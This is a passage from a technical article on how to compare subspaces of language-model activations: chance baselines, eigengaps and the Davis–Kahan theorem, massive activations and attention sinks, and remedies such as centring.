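which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for full overlap. GPT-2 gets 0.091/0.408 = 0.22 and Pythia-6.9B gets 0.245/0.971 = 0.25, so the excess over chance is about the same. Across the table, the three models with the highest raw overlaps (Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and GPT-2) have the three lowest rescaled ones.

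The rescaled value differs from the fraction of directions that two subspaces share. If two 455-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's stream shared some directions exactly and were otherwise random, they would need to share about 188 directions, or 41%, to reach an overlap of 0.683. In Pythia-6.9B, two 114-dimensional subspaces would need to share about 29, or 26%, to reach 0.274. The two models look alike on the rescaled value but different on the fraction of shared directions, so it's worth publishing the raw overlap and both dimensions alongside any corrected score.

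### Why uniformly random subspaces are too easy to beat

The chance level max(p, q)/d assumes that every direction in the layer is equally likely to appear in a subspace, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reviews evidence that a few dimensions of transformer activations have disproportionately large variance, often linked to token frequency. A truncated SVD therefore tends to keep the same few directions whatever the inputs are about.

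Suppose that 20 of a layer's 1,000 dimensions carry almost all the variance for any text, and that two unrelated kinds of prompt each have ten leading directions placed at random within those 20. Their average overlap is 10/20 = 0.5, while the uniform formula gives a chance level of 10/1,000 = 0.01. A paper could truthfully report an overlap 50 times that chance level, even though the two kinds of prompt share only what all text shares in that layer.

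Uniformly random subspaces are nevertheless a common baseline. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) compares a model's activations on its correct and incorrect answers and finds an overlap of about 1.0. It derives an expected overlap near zero for random subspaces and concludes that correct and incorrect answers have profound shared structure. This comparison shows that the overlap isn't a coincidence, but it can't rule out that any two batches of text from the same model would overlap almost as much.

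Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, use the same baseline on a model's outputs. They built a matrix of the scores that OLMo-1b gives to possible next tokens, with one row per opening text and columns for many continuations. They built a second matrix with nonsense continuations, made by shuffling the tokens, and compared the column spaces of the two matrices after a low-rank approximation. Many of the principal angles were close to 0°, a much larger fraction than for random subspaces. This is good evidence that relationships between the opening texts persist even when the continuations are nonsense. But the random baseline doesn't show how much of the agreement depends on the particular texts and how much comes from broad patterns that any such matrix would contain.

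### Keeping the spectrum

A stricter comparison, same-spectrum randomisation, keeps the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix but replaces its eigenvectors with random ones, so the variance is as uneven as in the real data but lies along different directions. Acharya and colleagues applied it to a method for carrying a concept's direction from one language to another. The method rescales the space using the covariance of the unembedding vectors, which turn a model's final activation into a score for each token, and then rotates one language onto the other. Across 17 models and four language pairs, it beat plain rotation in 50.3% of cases with the real covariance and in 51.0% with random eigenvectors (p = 0.95 for the difference), so the real eigenvectors made no measurable contribution.

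This randomisation still gives an expected subspace overlap of k/d. If both covariance matrices get independent random eigenvectors, their leading k eigenvectors span uniformly random subspaces. Keeping the eigenvalues makes no difference, because the overlap counts every retained direction equally. A stricter version must also keep the layer's high-variance directions. One way is to draw k random vectors from a normal distribution with the layer's overall covariance, take their span, and repeat to get a second subspace. In the example with 20 dominant dimensions, this gives the correct chance level of about 0.5.

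### Shuffling labels and matching magnitudes

Shuffling can produce either a low or a high reference value, depending on what is shuffled. If a researcher pools the harmful and harmless prompts and splits them at random into two groups, both groups are samples of the same mixture, so their overlap will be high. An overlap between the original groups that falls below this value is evidence that the two kinds of prompt differ, but an equal overlap doesn't show that they share anything unusual. To get a low reference value, the researcher has to shuffle in a way that breaks the structure the two sets supposedly share.

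Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. The paper studies models that misbehave broadly after training on bad advice in one narrow area. In each of four subject areas, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The four leading directions of the difference in activations formed a "persona" subspace for that area. The average overlap between areas was 0.513, which is 657 times the uniform chance level of 0.00078 for four directions in a layer of width 5,120.

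Nadaf then repeated the procedure with contrasts in style, such as formal against casual, and in topic. Across subject areas, the style subspaces overlapped at 0.801 (about 1,025 times chance) and the topic subspaces at 0.455 (about 582 times chance). An overlap several hundred times chance is therefore unremarkable for subspaces extracted this way. Permutation tests on the subject-area labels found no sign that persona was shared more than style (p = 0.99). Persona was shared more than topic (p = 0.002), but only by 0.058.

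Nadaf reasonably argues that style is an unfair comparison, because a formal register looks nearly the same in medicine as in code, so its subspaces will overlap anyway. The test must therefore be whether the directions shared by the four persona subspaces lie inside those shared by the style subspaces, as they should if persona were merely a kind of style. Their overlap was 0.182, below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance, and the overlap with topic was 0.097. These results, rather than the figure of 657, show that persona is largely distinct from style in this model.

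The same study has a similar result for single directions. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192 with the direction that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers. For a random direction the cosine was 0.0000029, thousands of times smaller. But the first step on ordinary, harmless chat had an even higher cosine than the insecure code, 0.0233. Any direction computed from real text would have beaten the random baseline.

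A baseline can also preserve the size of an effect while removing the structure of interest. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compares models by the distances between their next-token predictions on the same texts. It averages these distances over models to get a consensus, and each model's residual is its departure from that consensus. The leading eigenvectors of the residuals from different model families had an overlap of 0.698. Shuffling the words reduced this to 0.025, but a baseline matched for the magnitude of the displacements reached 0.636. Comparing the real value only with the shuffled one would therefore overstate the evidence for further shared structure. The matched baseline leaves only about 9% of the raw overlap to explain, so Picozzi describes what the models share beyond their common predictions as narrow.

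### Independently trained models

Another possible baseline is the same subspace in a separately trained model. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* used it for small transformers that learned modular addition in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. Within one model, the eight-dimensional answer subspaces of the two languages had a mean cosine of 0.944. Between independently trained models, the answer subspaces for the same language had a mean cosine of 0.216, and for random subspaces it was 0.211. (These are mean cosines. The chance level of the overlap would be 8/128, or 0.06.)

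This comparison between separately trained models rules out the possibility that all models trained on addition put their answers in the same coordinates. If they did, high overlap within a model would be little evidence about its two languages. Otherwise, the baseline is hardly stricter than random subspaces, and the two give nearly equal values. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so a subspace from one is close to a random subspace in the other. The baseline therefore doesn't preserve the high-variance directions particular to the model under study, as a subspace for an unrelated task in the same model would.

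For harmful and harmless prompts, a useful baseline would be the overlap between two other kinds of prompt in the same layer, such as questions about cooking and questions about travel, with the same number of prompts and directions. If cooking and travel overlap at 0.6, the same overlap between harmful and harmless prompts is ordinary for that layer, even if it is far above k/d.

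## Why the top directions can disagree when the subspaces agree

Suppose one set of activations, A, has variance 1.01 along the first coordinate axis e₁, 0.99 along e₂ and 0.10 along e₃. A second set, B, has variance 0.99 along e₁ and 1.01 along e₂, and is otherwise the same. The top direction is e₁ for A and e₂ for B. These are perpendicular, so the top-direction score is 0. But if we keep two directions from each set, both activation subspaces are the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂, so both principal angles are 0° and the overlap is 1.

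The table of dot products, M, has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The top-direction score depends only on the upper-left entry, which is 0, but the agreement between the subspaces appears in the two off-diagonal entries, which are both 1.

### Near ties between variances

In this example, small changes in variance can turn the top direction a long way because the variance is nearly the same in every direction within the plane. In set A, the variance along a direction at angle φ from e₁ is 1 + 0.01 cos 2φ, which is 1.01 at 0°, 1.00 at 45° and 0.99 at 90°. The top direction is the one with the most variance, so lowering the variance at 0° and raising the variance at 90° by slightly more than 0.01 each turns the top direction by 90°.

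The variances don't have to be this close for the top directions to disagree if the two sets of prompts differ in composition. Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1. With one prompt per month, the sum of squared projections is 6 along every direction in the plane of the circle, so there is no unique top direction. Now suppose one set has a second January and a second July, which sit at opposite ends of e₁, and the other has a second April and a second October, at opposite ends of e₂. The sums become 8 along e₁ and 6 along e₂ in the first set, and 6 and 8 in the second. The top directions are again perpendicular, although the model represents each month the same way in both sets.

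A rotation is harder to detect than a swap like this, which can be found by comparing every direction in one set with every direction in the other. *Singular Vectors Under Random Perturbation* (Vu, 2010) gives an example from Rajendra Bhatia's textbook *Matrix Analysis*. It starts with a diagonal matrix with entries 1 + ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number, and adds a perturbation with rows (−ε, ε) and (ε, ε). The sum has rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). Its singular values are still 1 + ε and 1 − ε, but its singular vectors are now (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, at 45° to the original ones. If we read the two matrices as covariance matrices, the top-direction score is 0.5 however small ε is. Every other pairing of the directions also has a squared cosine of 0.5, so reordering them doesn't improve the match.

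For two directions with variances a > b, a covariance of c between them turns the top direction by an angle φ, where

tan 2φ = 2c/(a − b).

With variances of 1.01 and 0.99 along two axes, a covariance of 0.01 turns the top direction 22.5° away from the first axis. If the second variance is 0.10 instead, the same covariance turns it by only 0.6°.

Ties also affect software. According to the documentation for *torch.linalg.svd*, the SVD function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, singular vectors are neither unique nor continuous functions of the matrix, and different hardware may return different ones. The documentation attributes the non-uniqueness to the arbitrary sign, which has no effect once the cosine is squared. An exact tie is worse because any perpendicular pair of directions in the tied plane is correct, so two machines could process the same activations and return top directions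 with a score anywhere between 0 and 1. The documentation also notes that gradients computed through the singular vectors become unstable when two singular values are nearly equal, since the calculation divides by σᵢ² − σⱼ². For centred data, this is n − 1 times the difference between the two variances.

### The Davis–Kahan theorem

The eigengap is the difference between the last variance kept and the first variance dropped. In set A it is 0.02 if we keep one direction, and 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 if we keep two. Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved in 1970 that the size of a gap of this kind limits how far a subspace can turn when the matrix changes. Their theorem, as statisticians usually state it, involves the eigenvalues of both the original matrix and the changed one. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, derived a version that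 needs only the original eigenvalues. For the k leading directions of covariance matrices C and C′,

√(Σ sin² θᵢ) ≤ 2‖C′ − C‖_F / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁),

where λₖ is the k-th largest variance of C and ‖C′ − C‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference. The left side is at least as large as the sine of the largest principal angle, so that sine obeys the same limit: at most twice the perturbation divided by the eigengap.

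Suppose something changes the covariance matrix of set A by 0.05. For the top direction, the bound is 2 × 0.05/0.02 = 5. No sine exceeds 1, so this bound doesn't limit how far the top direction can turn. For the plane, the bound is 2 × 0.05/0.89 = 0.112, so the largest principal angle is at most 6.5°. Squaring 0.112 and dividing by 2 gives an upper bound on the average squared sine, so the overlap is at least 0.994.

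A covariance of 0.035 between e₁ and e₂ turns the top direction by 37° but doesn't move the plane. The same covariance between e₂ and e₃ tilts the plane by 2.3° but doesn't move the top direction. Both perturbations have a size of 0.05.

The 6.5° figure depends on how we measure the perturbation. Yu and colleagues also give a bound in terms of the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. That bound has an extra factor of √k, so if the operator norm is 0.05, the limit for the plane is 9.1°.

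When we compare two kinds of prompt, the "perturbation" is the difference between their covariance matrices, which may be large. The theorem then often gives no useful limit for the subspace either, so we have to measure the overlap directly. It still helps us interpret results such as Llorente-Saguer's angle of 78° between the main directions of harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen3.5. That angle could reflect a real difference in what varies, or a near tie between variances that puts the same directions in a different order in each set. We could check whether a near tie is plausible by looking at the first few variances of each set.

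The bound describes the worst case, and Yu and colleagues show that its constant can't be improved. In their example, the k leading variances are all 3 and the others are all 1, so the eigengap is 2. Lowering the leading variances to just under 2 and raising k of the others to 2, a change of about half the eigengap in each, replaces the leading subspace with an orthogonal one.

When the eigengap is small, the top direction can turn, but only if the perturbation mixes or reorders the nearly tied directions. Random noise usually does this less than in the worst case. Vu studied n × n matrices of low rank r with random noise of +1 or −1 added to every entry. The classical theorem guarantees an accurate top singular vector only when the gap between the first two singular values is of order √n. Vu proved that a gap of order √(r log n) is enough, provided that the largest singular value is big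 enough. For n = 10,000 and r = 10, that is roughly 10 instead of 100, ignoring constants. This result is reassuring about noise spread evenly over a matrix, but less so about noise from a finite sample of prompts, which has a different form, and not at all about systematic differences between two kinds of prompt.

### A reference direction spread over several components

The top direction can also be a poor match for a direction that the subspace contains. Researchers often start with a reference direction whose meaning they think they know, and ask whether it appears among the leading directions of a data set. If the reference is an equal mix of the first five components, (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅)/√5, its cosine with each component is 1/√5, or 0.45. The angle is 63° and the squared cosine is 0.2. Because the components are perpendicular, the squared cosine with their span is the sum of the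 five squared cosines, which is 1. The reference therefore lies entirely inside the subspace, but a researcher who checked only the first component would account for just a fifth of the reference's squared length.

*SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) makes this kind of comparison for refusal. It compares a reference direction with a five-dimensional subspace at one layer in each of eight chat models. The reference direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and benign requests, which earlier work had linked to refusal. The subspace comes from contrastive PCA, a variant of PCA that finds directions with large variance in one data set and small variance in another. Here the two data sets are the activations of the chat model and of its base model, the version before instruction tuning, on the same 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions. The first component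 is therefore not the usual PC1, but the components are still perpendicular, so the same geometry applies.

In five of the eight models, the reference direction lay within 20° of the subspace, at angles from 8.1° in Yi-1.5-9B to 17.4° in OpenChat-3.5. In these five models, the subspace contained between 91% and 98% of the direction's squared length. The angle was 29.1° in SOLAR-10.7B, 40.8° in Nous-Hermes-2 and 76.7° in Starling-7B. In Starling-7B, the subspace contained only 5% of the squared length.

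Lee and colleagues distinguish this result from agreement with the first component. In a separate analysis of four models, the cosine between the reference and the first contrastive component, averaged over layers, was only 0.10 to 0.33. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, which appears in both analyses, the reference was 8.8° from the subspace, but its average cosine with the first component was 0.10, which corresponds to about 84°. We can't attribute the whole difference to the reference being spread over several components, because the 8.8° comes from the layer where the two kinds of prompt were furthest apart and the 0.10 is an average over every layer. The pattern was similar with ordinary PCA, where the component closest to the reference was the first in Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, but the third in Llama-3.1 and the ninth in Mistral.

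A five-dimensional subspace overlaps more by chance than a single component does, but in a layer of width 4,096 the expected overlap is still only 5/4,096, or about 0.001, so the extra dimensions alone can't explain angles below 20°. Five leading directions from unrelated prompts would be a stricter baseline.

### Unstable features in sparse autoencoders

Similarly, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds often learn different directions, or features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the features that don't reappear with a new seed often reflect different choices of basis for the same region of activation space.

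Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on activations from one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues then took the leading singular directions of the unstable features in one run and measured how well they captured the unstable features of another. These directions did almost as well as the other run's own singular directions.

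Chance could account for much of this agreement. The unstable features have an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they spread over) of about 59% to 65% of the layer's width, and a random subspace with 60% of the layer's dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of any set of features. Gerasimov and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from artificial 32-dimensional data with known features, 80 in general positions and 20 in a single plane. Across seeds, the autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspace the autoencoders learned for those features was still more similar across seeds than chance would predict. The experiment shows that a shared plane is enough to produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove all unstable features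 in real models arise this way.

Individual directions and their span can also both be fairly reproducible. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) learns a set of directions for each of seven model families, with five runs per model. The mean cosine of the principal angles between runs was 0.81 to 0.89, and many, but not all, of the individual directions matched too. The runs for each model all started from the same PCA directions, which probably helped them agree.

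### When the top direction is stable

A single direction can be more reliable than a subspace. The four prompts in the first worked example have variances of 133.3, 33.3 and 1.3, so the eigengap is 100 for the top direction and 32 for the plane of the top two directions. If the covariance matrix changes by 10, the bound allows the top direction to turn by at most 11.5° and the plane by at most 39°. If the question is only about the top direction, the top-direction score is a reasonable measure when the first variance is well above the second in both sets.

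Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) found close agreement between single directions in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B. They asked the tuned model to play 275 roles, such as a bard or a consultant, and averaged its activations over the responses for each role. They subtracted the overall mean from these averages and ran PCA. To get matching data for the base model, they fed it the tuned model's responses. The cosines between the first three components of the two versions were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, or angles of 22°, 30° and 34°.

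In the tuned model, four components held 70% of the variance, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. This concentration allows large eigengaps but doesn't guarantee them, since the four components could hold equal shares. The comparison was also favourable because both versions processed the same text, so instruction tuning was the only source of disagreement.

The three cosines are the diagonal entries of M for the two three-dimensional subspaces. Their squares (0.86, 0.76 and 0.69) average 0.77, so the overlap is at least 0.77, and higher if any off-diagonal entry is nonzero. The third component of one version has 31% of its squared length outside the third component of the other. This 31% could lie in the other version's first two components, which would mean that training had only rotated directions within a shared subspace, or it could lie partly or wholly outside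 all three. The published cosines don't distinguish between these cases.

Agreement fell more sharply between different models. Because the models don't share coordinates, Lu and colleagues compared how the roles were arranged along each component. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and close to zero with Gemma. Later components often have variances close to their neighbours', so we should expect some decline even if the models share a subspace. Genuine differences between the models would also produce this pattern, and comparing components one at a time can't separate the two explanations.

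In their experiments, Lu and colleagues mostly used a direction that doesn't depend on the order of the variances. They subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average when the model answered as its usual assistant. In the middle layer of each model, this direction had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component. They recommend it over the first component for work on other models, where the first component may capture something else. Near ties between variances don't affect a difference between two averages, but researchers can only use this method when they already know which two groups to contrast.

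## Why the top directions can agree when the subspaces differ

Suppose two sets of activations, A and B, have the same top direction, e₁, which carries 99% of the variance in each. We keep ten directions from each set. The other nine split the remaining 1% of the variance equally, and each of A's nine is orthogonal to each of B's. The top-direction score is 1. The table of dot products, M, has a 1 in its upper-left corner and zeros everywhere else, so one principal angle is 0° and the other nine are 90°. The overlap is 1/10 = 0.1, the lowest possible when the top-direction score is 1.

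The eigengap after the first direction is about 98.9% of the total variance, so the top direction hardly changes between samples of prompts. The score would be close to 1 every time, so collecting more data would not reveal the problem.

### Weighting directions by variance

The overlap gives the nine minor directions nine tenths of the weight, although they hold only 1% of the variance. A natural response is to weight each direction by its variance. One way is to measure the share of A's variance that lies inside B's subspace:

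weighted overlap = tr(P_B C_A) / tr(C_A) = Σ wᵢ ‖P_B aᵢ‖²,

where C_A is the covariance matrix of A and wᵢ is the share of A's variance along its i-th direction, aᵢ. In the example this gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. Another way is to treat the two covariance matrices as long lists of numbers and take the cosine between them. That squares the variances, so the score is even higher, at 0.99999. With variances this uneven, both weighted scores depend on little except the top direction, so they repeat the fault of the top-direction score.

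Delisle and Tan found the same fault in a standard test of sparse autoencoders, which measures how much of the activation variance the autoencoder reconstructs. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reconstructed 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. PC1 accounted for so much of the total that errors in the other directions barely affected the score.

Uniformly random subspaces are as weak a baseline for a weighted score as for the overlap. *DecodeShare* (2026) proves that whenever the variances are unequal, the k directions of greatest variance capture a larger share of the variance than the k/d that a random subspace captures on average.

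Weighting still makes sense, because directions with little variance may be noise, or the model may not use them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a data-weighted cosine similarity to compare parts of an attention layer, and points out that model weights have no effect on an input if they read only from directions orthogonal to its activations. Noise could also produce the numbers in our example. If the nine minor directions were random in a layer of width 1,000, two samples of the same data would have an overlap of about 0.11, and the weighted score of 0.99 would be the better description. To find out whether these directions are noise, we would have to check whether A's nine minor directions reappear in a second sample of A.

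A simple precaution is to compute the weighted score with and without the top direction. In the example, removing e₁ lowers the score from 0.99 to 0, so all the agreement came from e₁.

### The mean activation in uncentred data

In language models, a shared top direction often has little to do with the prompts. If the researcher hasn't centred the data, the usual cause is the mean activation, as in the raw version of the four-prompt example. For n inputs with mean μ and covariance matrix C (dividing by n),

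XᵀX / n = C + μμᵀ.

The second term adds the squared length of the mean μ along the direction of μ and nothing at right angles to it. If μ has length 10 and no direction has a variance above 1, the top direction is within 1° of μ. Activations from two sets of prompts in the same layer often have similar means, so their top directions can agree even when the subspaces differ.

The same thing happens in weight matrices. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a cosine close to 1 between the average row of the unembedding matrix and its first right singular vector in Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B.

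A shared mean also inflates ordinary cosines between vectors. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracks the average embedding of a population of agents over two months. The cosine between successive averages was about 0.96, but subtracting the overall mean lowered it to between 0.36 and 0.39. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between the centres of activation clusters in Pythia-160M from 0.362 to 0.002.

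Centring alone would produce a value near zero, so the centred value is little evidence about how the clusters are arranged. *Ablating Archetypes* treats it as consistent with cluster centres that point evenly in all directions. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have equal lengths after their mean is subtracted, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the data. This is −0.5 for three vectors and close to 0 for a large number. The drop from 0.362 does show that the mean inflated the original cosines.

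### Massive activations in centred data

Centring doesn't help much when a few tokens have enormous values in a few coordinates. Suppose one token in 128 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have values near 0, while ordinary variation contributes a variance of 1 in each of the layer's 1,000 dimensions. The mean along that direction is about 8, so centring only reduces the 1,000 to 992. The variance along the direction is about 7,750, compared with 1,000 for all the ordinary variation together, so this direction accounts for 89% of the total variance.

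Delisle and Tan measured the effect in the middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using centred activations on Wikipedia text. PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 was only 18° from the mean activation even though they had subtracted the mean, probably because the same few tokens also shift the mean in their direction.

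They then left out certain tokens and refitted PC1. The table gives its share of the variance for six of the models. Special tokens are markers that the tokenizer inserts, for example at the start of a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
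| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of PC1's dominance comes from the first position. In the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, other tokens have massive activations too. Tokenizer settings also affect the result. When Delisle and Tan stopped Llama's tokenizer from adding its start marker, PC1 still held 91.3% of the variance after they excluded the first position.

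PC1's share of the variance depends on the layer as well. In Pythia-160M, PC1 explained 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 93% after layer 3 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model it never explained much more than 5%, so its dominance comes from training.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also linked large values to low dimension. Values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, and models with such large middle-layer activations needed only one or two components to cover 50% to 90% of the variance. Models whose values grew gradually, to a maximum of 30 or 40, needed hundreds. Llama-3-8B was in the second group, which is compatible with Delisle and Tan's 97% for Llama-3.1-8B if few of the study's words came first in their texts.

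Delisle and Tan's matrices have one row per token. With one row per prompt, the effect depends on how the researcher turns a prompt into a single vector. Taking the maximum over tokens, as Llorente-Saguer did, can give almost the same large value for every prompt, which centring then removes. Averaging over tokens is riskier because a first-token value of 1,000 adds 100 to the average for a ten-token prompt but 50 for a twenty-token prompt. The top direction may then mostly reflect prompt length, even after centring. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with uncentred averages. The cosine was about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, until the first position was excluded.

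### Attention sinks

Massive activations are part of how transformers control attention. Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far, and many heads put much of it on an attention sink, a token that carries little information. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models.

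*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) explains how a massive activation attracts this attention. An early feed-forward layer writes a huge value into one coordinate of the first token's activation. Before the next attention step, the model rescales each activation to a standard size. If one coordinate is 1,000 and the others are around 1, the rescaled vector points almost exactly along that coordinate, whatever the text. The first token's key, the vector that heads compare with their queries to determine where to attend, is therefore nearly the same in every text, and some heads tend to produce queries that match it.

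To test whether massive activations cause sinks, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The sink rate, which measures how common sinks are among the heads, fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to 0. The activations also no longer collapsed onto a single direction. Their entropy, which measures how evenly they spread over directions, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. Good performance still seems to depend on keeping some of the sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that removing it entirely made performance consistently worse, while moderately weakening it improved results.

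The sink can depend on a token's position rather than its content. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that erasing the start token's content barely changed the sink, but removing the signal that marks the first position largely destroyed it.

Delisle and Tan's interventions support the view that PC1 is important to the model but carries little of the text's content. Replacing every token's PC1 coefficient with the overall average raised Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61 and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same to a random direction had almost no effect. When they used the average for each token position instead, Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44, but Llama's stayed at 2.60, so only the part of Llama's coefficient that varies with position affected its loss. For Qwen, simple classifiers trained on the activations averaged 86.2% accuracy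 over four text-classification tasks, compared with 86.3% without PC1 and 38.7% with PC1 alone. If two kinds of prompt share a top direction like this one, the top-direction score mostly reflects an attention mechanism that operates on all text.

### Dominant components in published similarity scores

Similar problems have affected comparisons in data space. Many of these use centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares how two layers arrange the same inputs and gives the most weight to high-variance directions. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found large blocks of layers in image classifiers that had high CKA with one another. Removing the first principal component from the activations nearly eliminated the blocks. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traced the blocks to a small number of visually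 similar images that activated those layers very strongly. The visual feature these images shared differed between training runs.

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two Llama 2 chat models. The top component was almost perfectly correlated between neighbouring layers, and the CKA between layers depended largely on the top three components.

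A few coordinates can greatly change how similar two models' activations appear. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-1.7B-Base to imitate the activations of the larger Qwen3-4B. Before this training, the CKA between the models' middle layers was already 0.98 to 0.99, although the smaller model scored 24.5% on a set of maths problems and the larger scored 82.9%. After linear maps brought the two models' activations into a common space, the cosine between them was 0.88. Masking the 1% of coordinates with the largest average activations (20 of 2,048 in the smaller model and 25 of 2,560 in the larger) reduced it to 0.29.

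Masking the same coordinates in the training target made the imitation worse. The smaller model's final score on the maths problems was 5.6% with the mask and 11.3% without it. Both scores are far below the untrained model's 24.5%, so this is weak evidence about what the coordinates contribute. But it shows that a coordinate can distort a similarity score and still affect training.

### Remedies and their costs

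Centring is the easiest remedy, but it leaves most of the variance from massive activations. Centring two sets separately also removes the difference between their averages, which accounted for most of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

Dropping the first position works for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B with its default start marker. For other models, it may be better to drop tokens with unusually long activation vectors, wherever they occur. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations longer than five times the median, and PC1's share at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff is a matter of judgement. At layer 30, a cutoff of ten times the median reduced PC1's share from 75% to 8%, but a cutoff of twenty times removed no activations.

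Dropping tokens also means the result applies only to the remaining tokens, and it can't help when nearly every token has the extreme value. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes last-layer coordinates that are extreme on most inputs and shows they generally help the model predict frequent words.

Projecting out the shared direction keeps every token. In our example, removing e₁ from both sets leaves two nine-dimensional subspaces with an overlap of 0. But real top directions rarely match exactly. Suppose they are 5° apart and we remove only A's top direction from both sets. B keeps sin² 5°, or 0.76%, of the variance along its own top direction, which is about 0.75% of its original total. Each of its minor directions has 0.11%, so this remnant becomes B's new top direction. Removing both top directions from both sets prevents this.

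The removed direction may also carry something of interest. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) uses the overlap to measure this loss. For two subspaces of the same dimension, the overlap is the average share of squared length that the basis vectors of one lose when we project out the other. In our example, projecting out e₁ alone removes a tenth of the squared length of B's basis vectors but 99% of B's variance.

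Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, tested the effect of removing a shared direction in Moshi, a speech model. For each of four emotions, Kuli subtracted the average activation on neutral recordings from the average on emotional ones, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations to change how it spoke. The directions for angry and happy had a cosine of 0.69. Removing the top right singular vector of the four directions lowered that cosine to −0.56, but it also lowered an emotion classifier's average anger score, on speech meant to sound angry, from 0.184 to 0.016. Removing only half of the component along that vector instead raised the score to 0.288. The shared direction evidently carried part of what made the speech sound angry.

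The cosine of −0.56 is partly an artefact of the method. The remainders of the four directions, each weighted by how much of the shared direction the original contained, sum to zero by the definition of a singular vector, so they can't all point the same way. If three emotions had contained equal amounts of the shared direction and the fourth none, and the three remainders had equal lengths, the average cosine between those three would have been −0.5 whatever the emotions were.

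Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so no single coordinate can dominate, but coordinates containing mostly noise then count as much as the rest. The divisors must also be the same for both sets, because rescaling individual coordinates changes angles. If the first coordinate's standard deviation is 1 in both sets, but the second's is 1 in one set and 3 in the other, standardising each set separately turns the shared direction (1, 1) into (1, 1) and (1, 0.33), which are 27° apart.

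Standardising isn't always necessary. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that one coordinate of Llama-3.1 held 32% of the variance, but only at positions within the text. At the token where the model's response is determined, the activations spread over about 10 effective dimensions before standardising and 14 after. Checking for a dominant coordinate at the positions under study is therefore better than relying on a figure for the whole layer.

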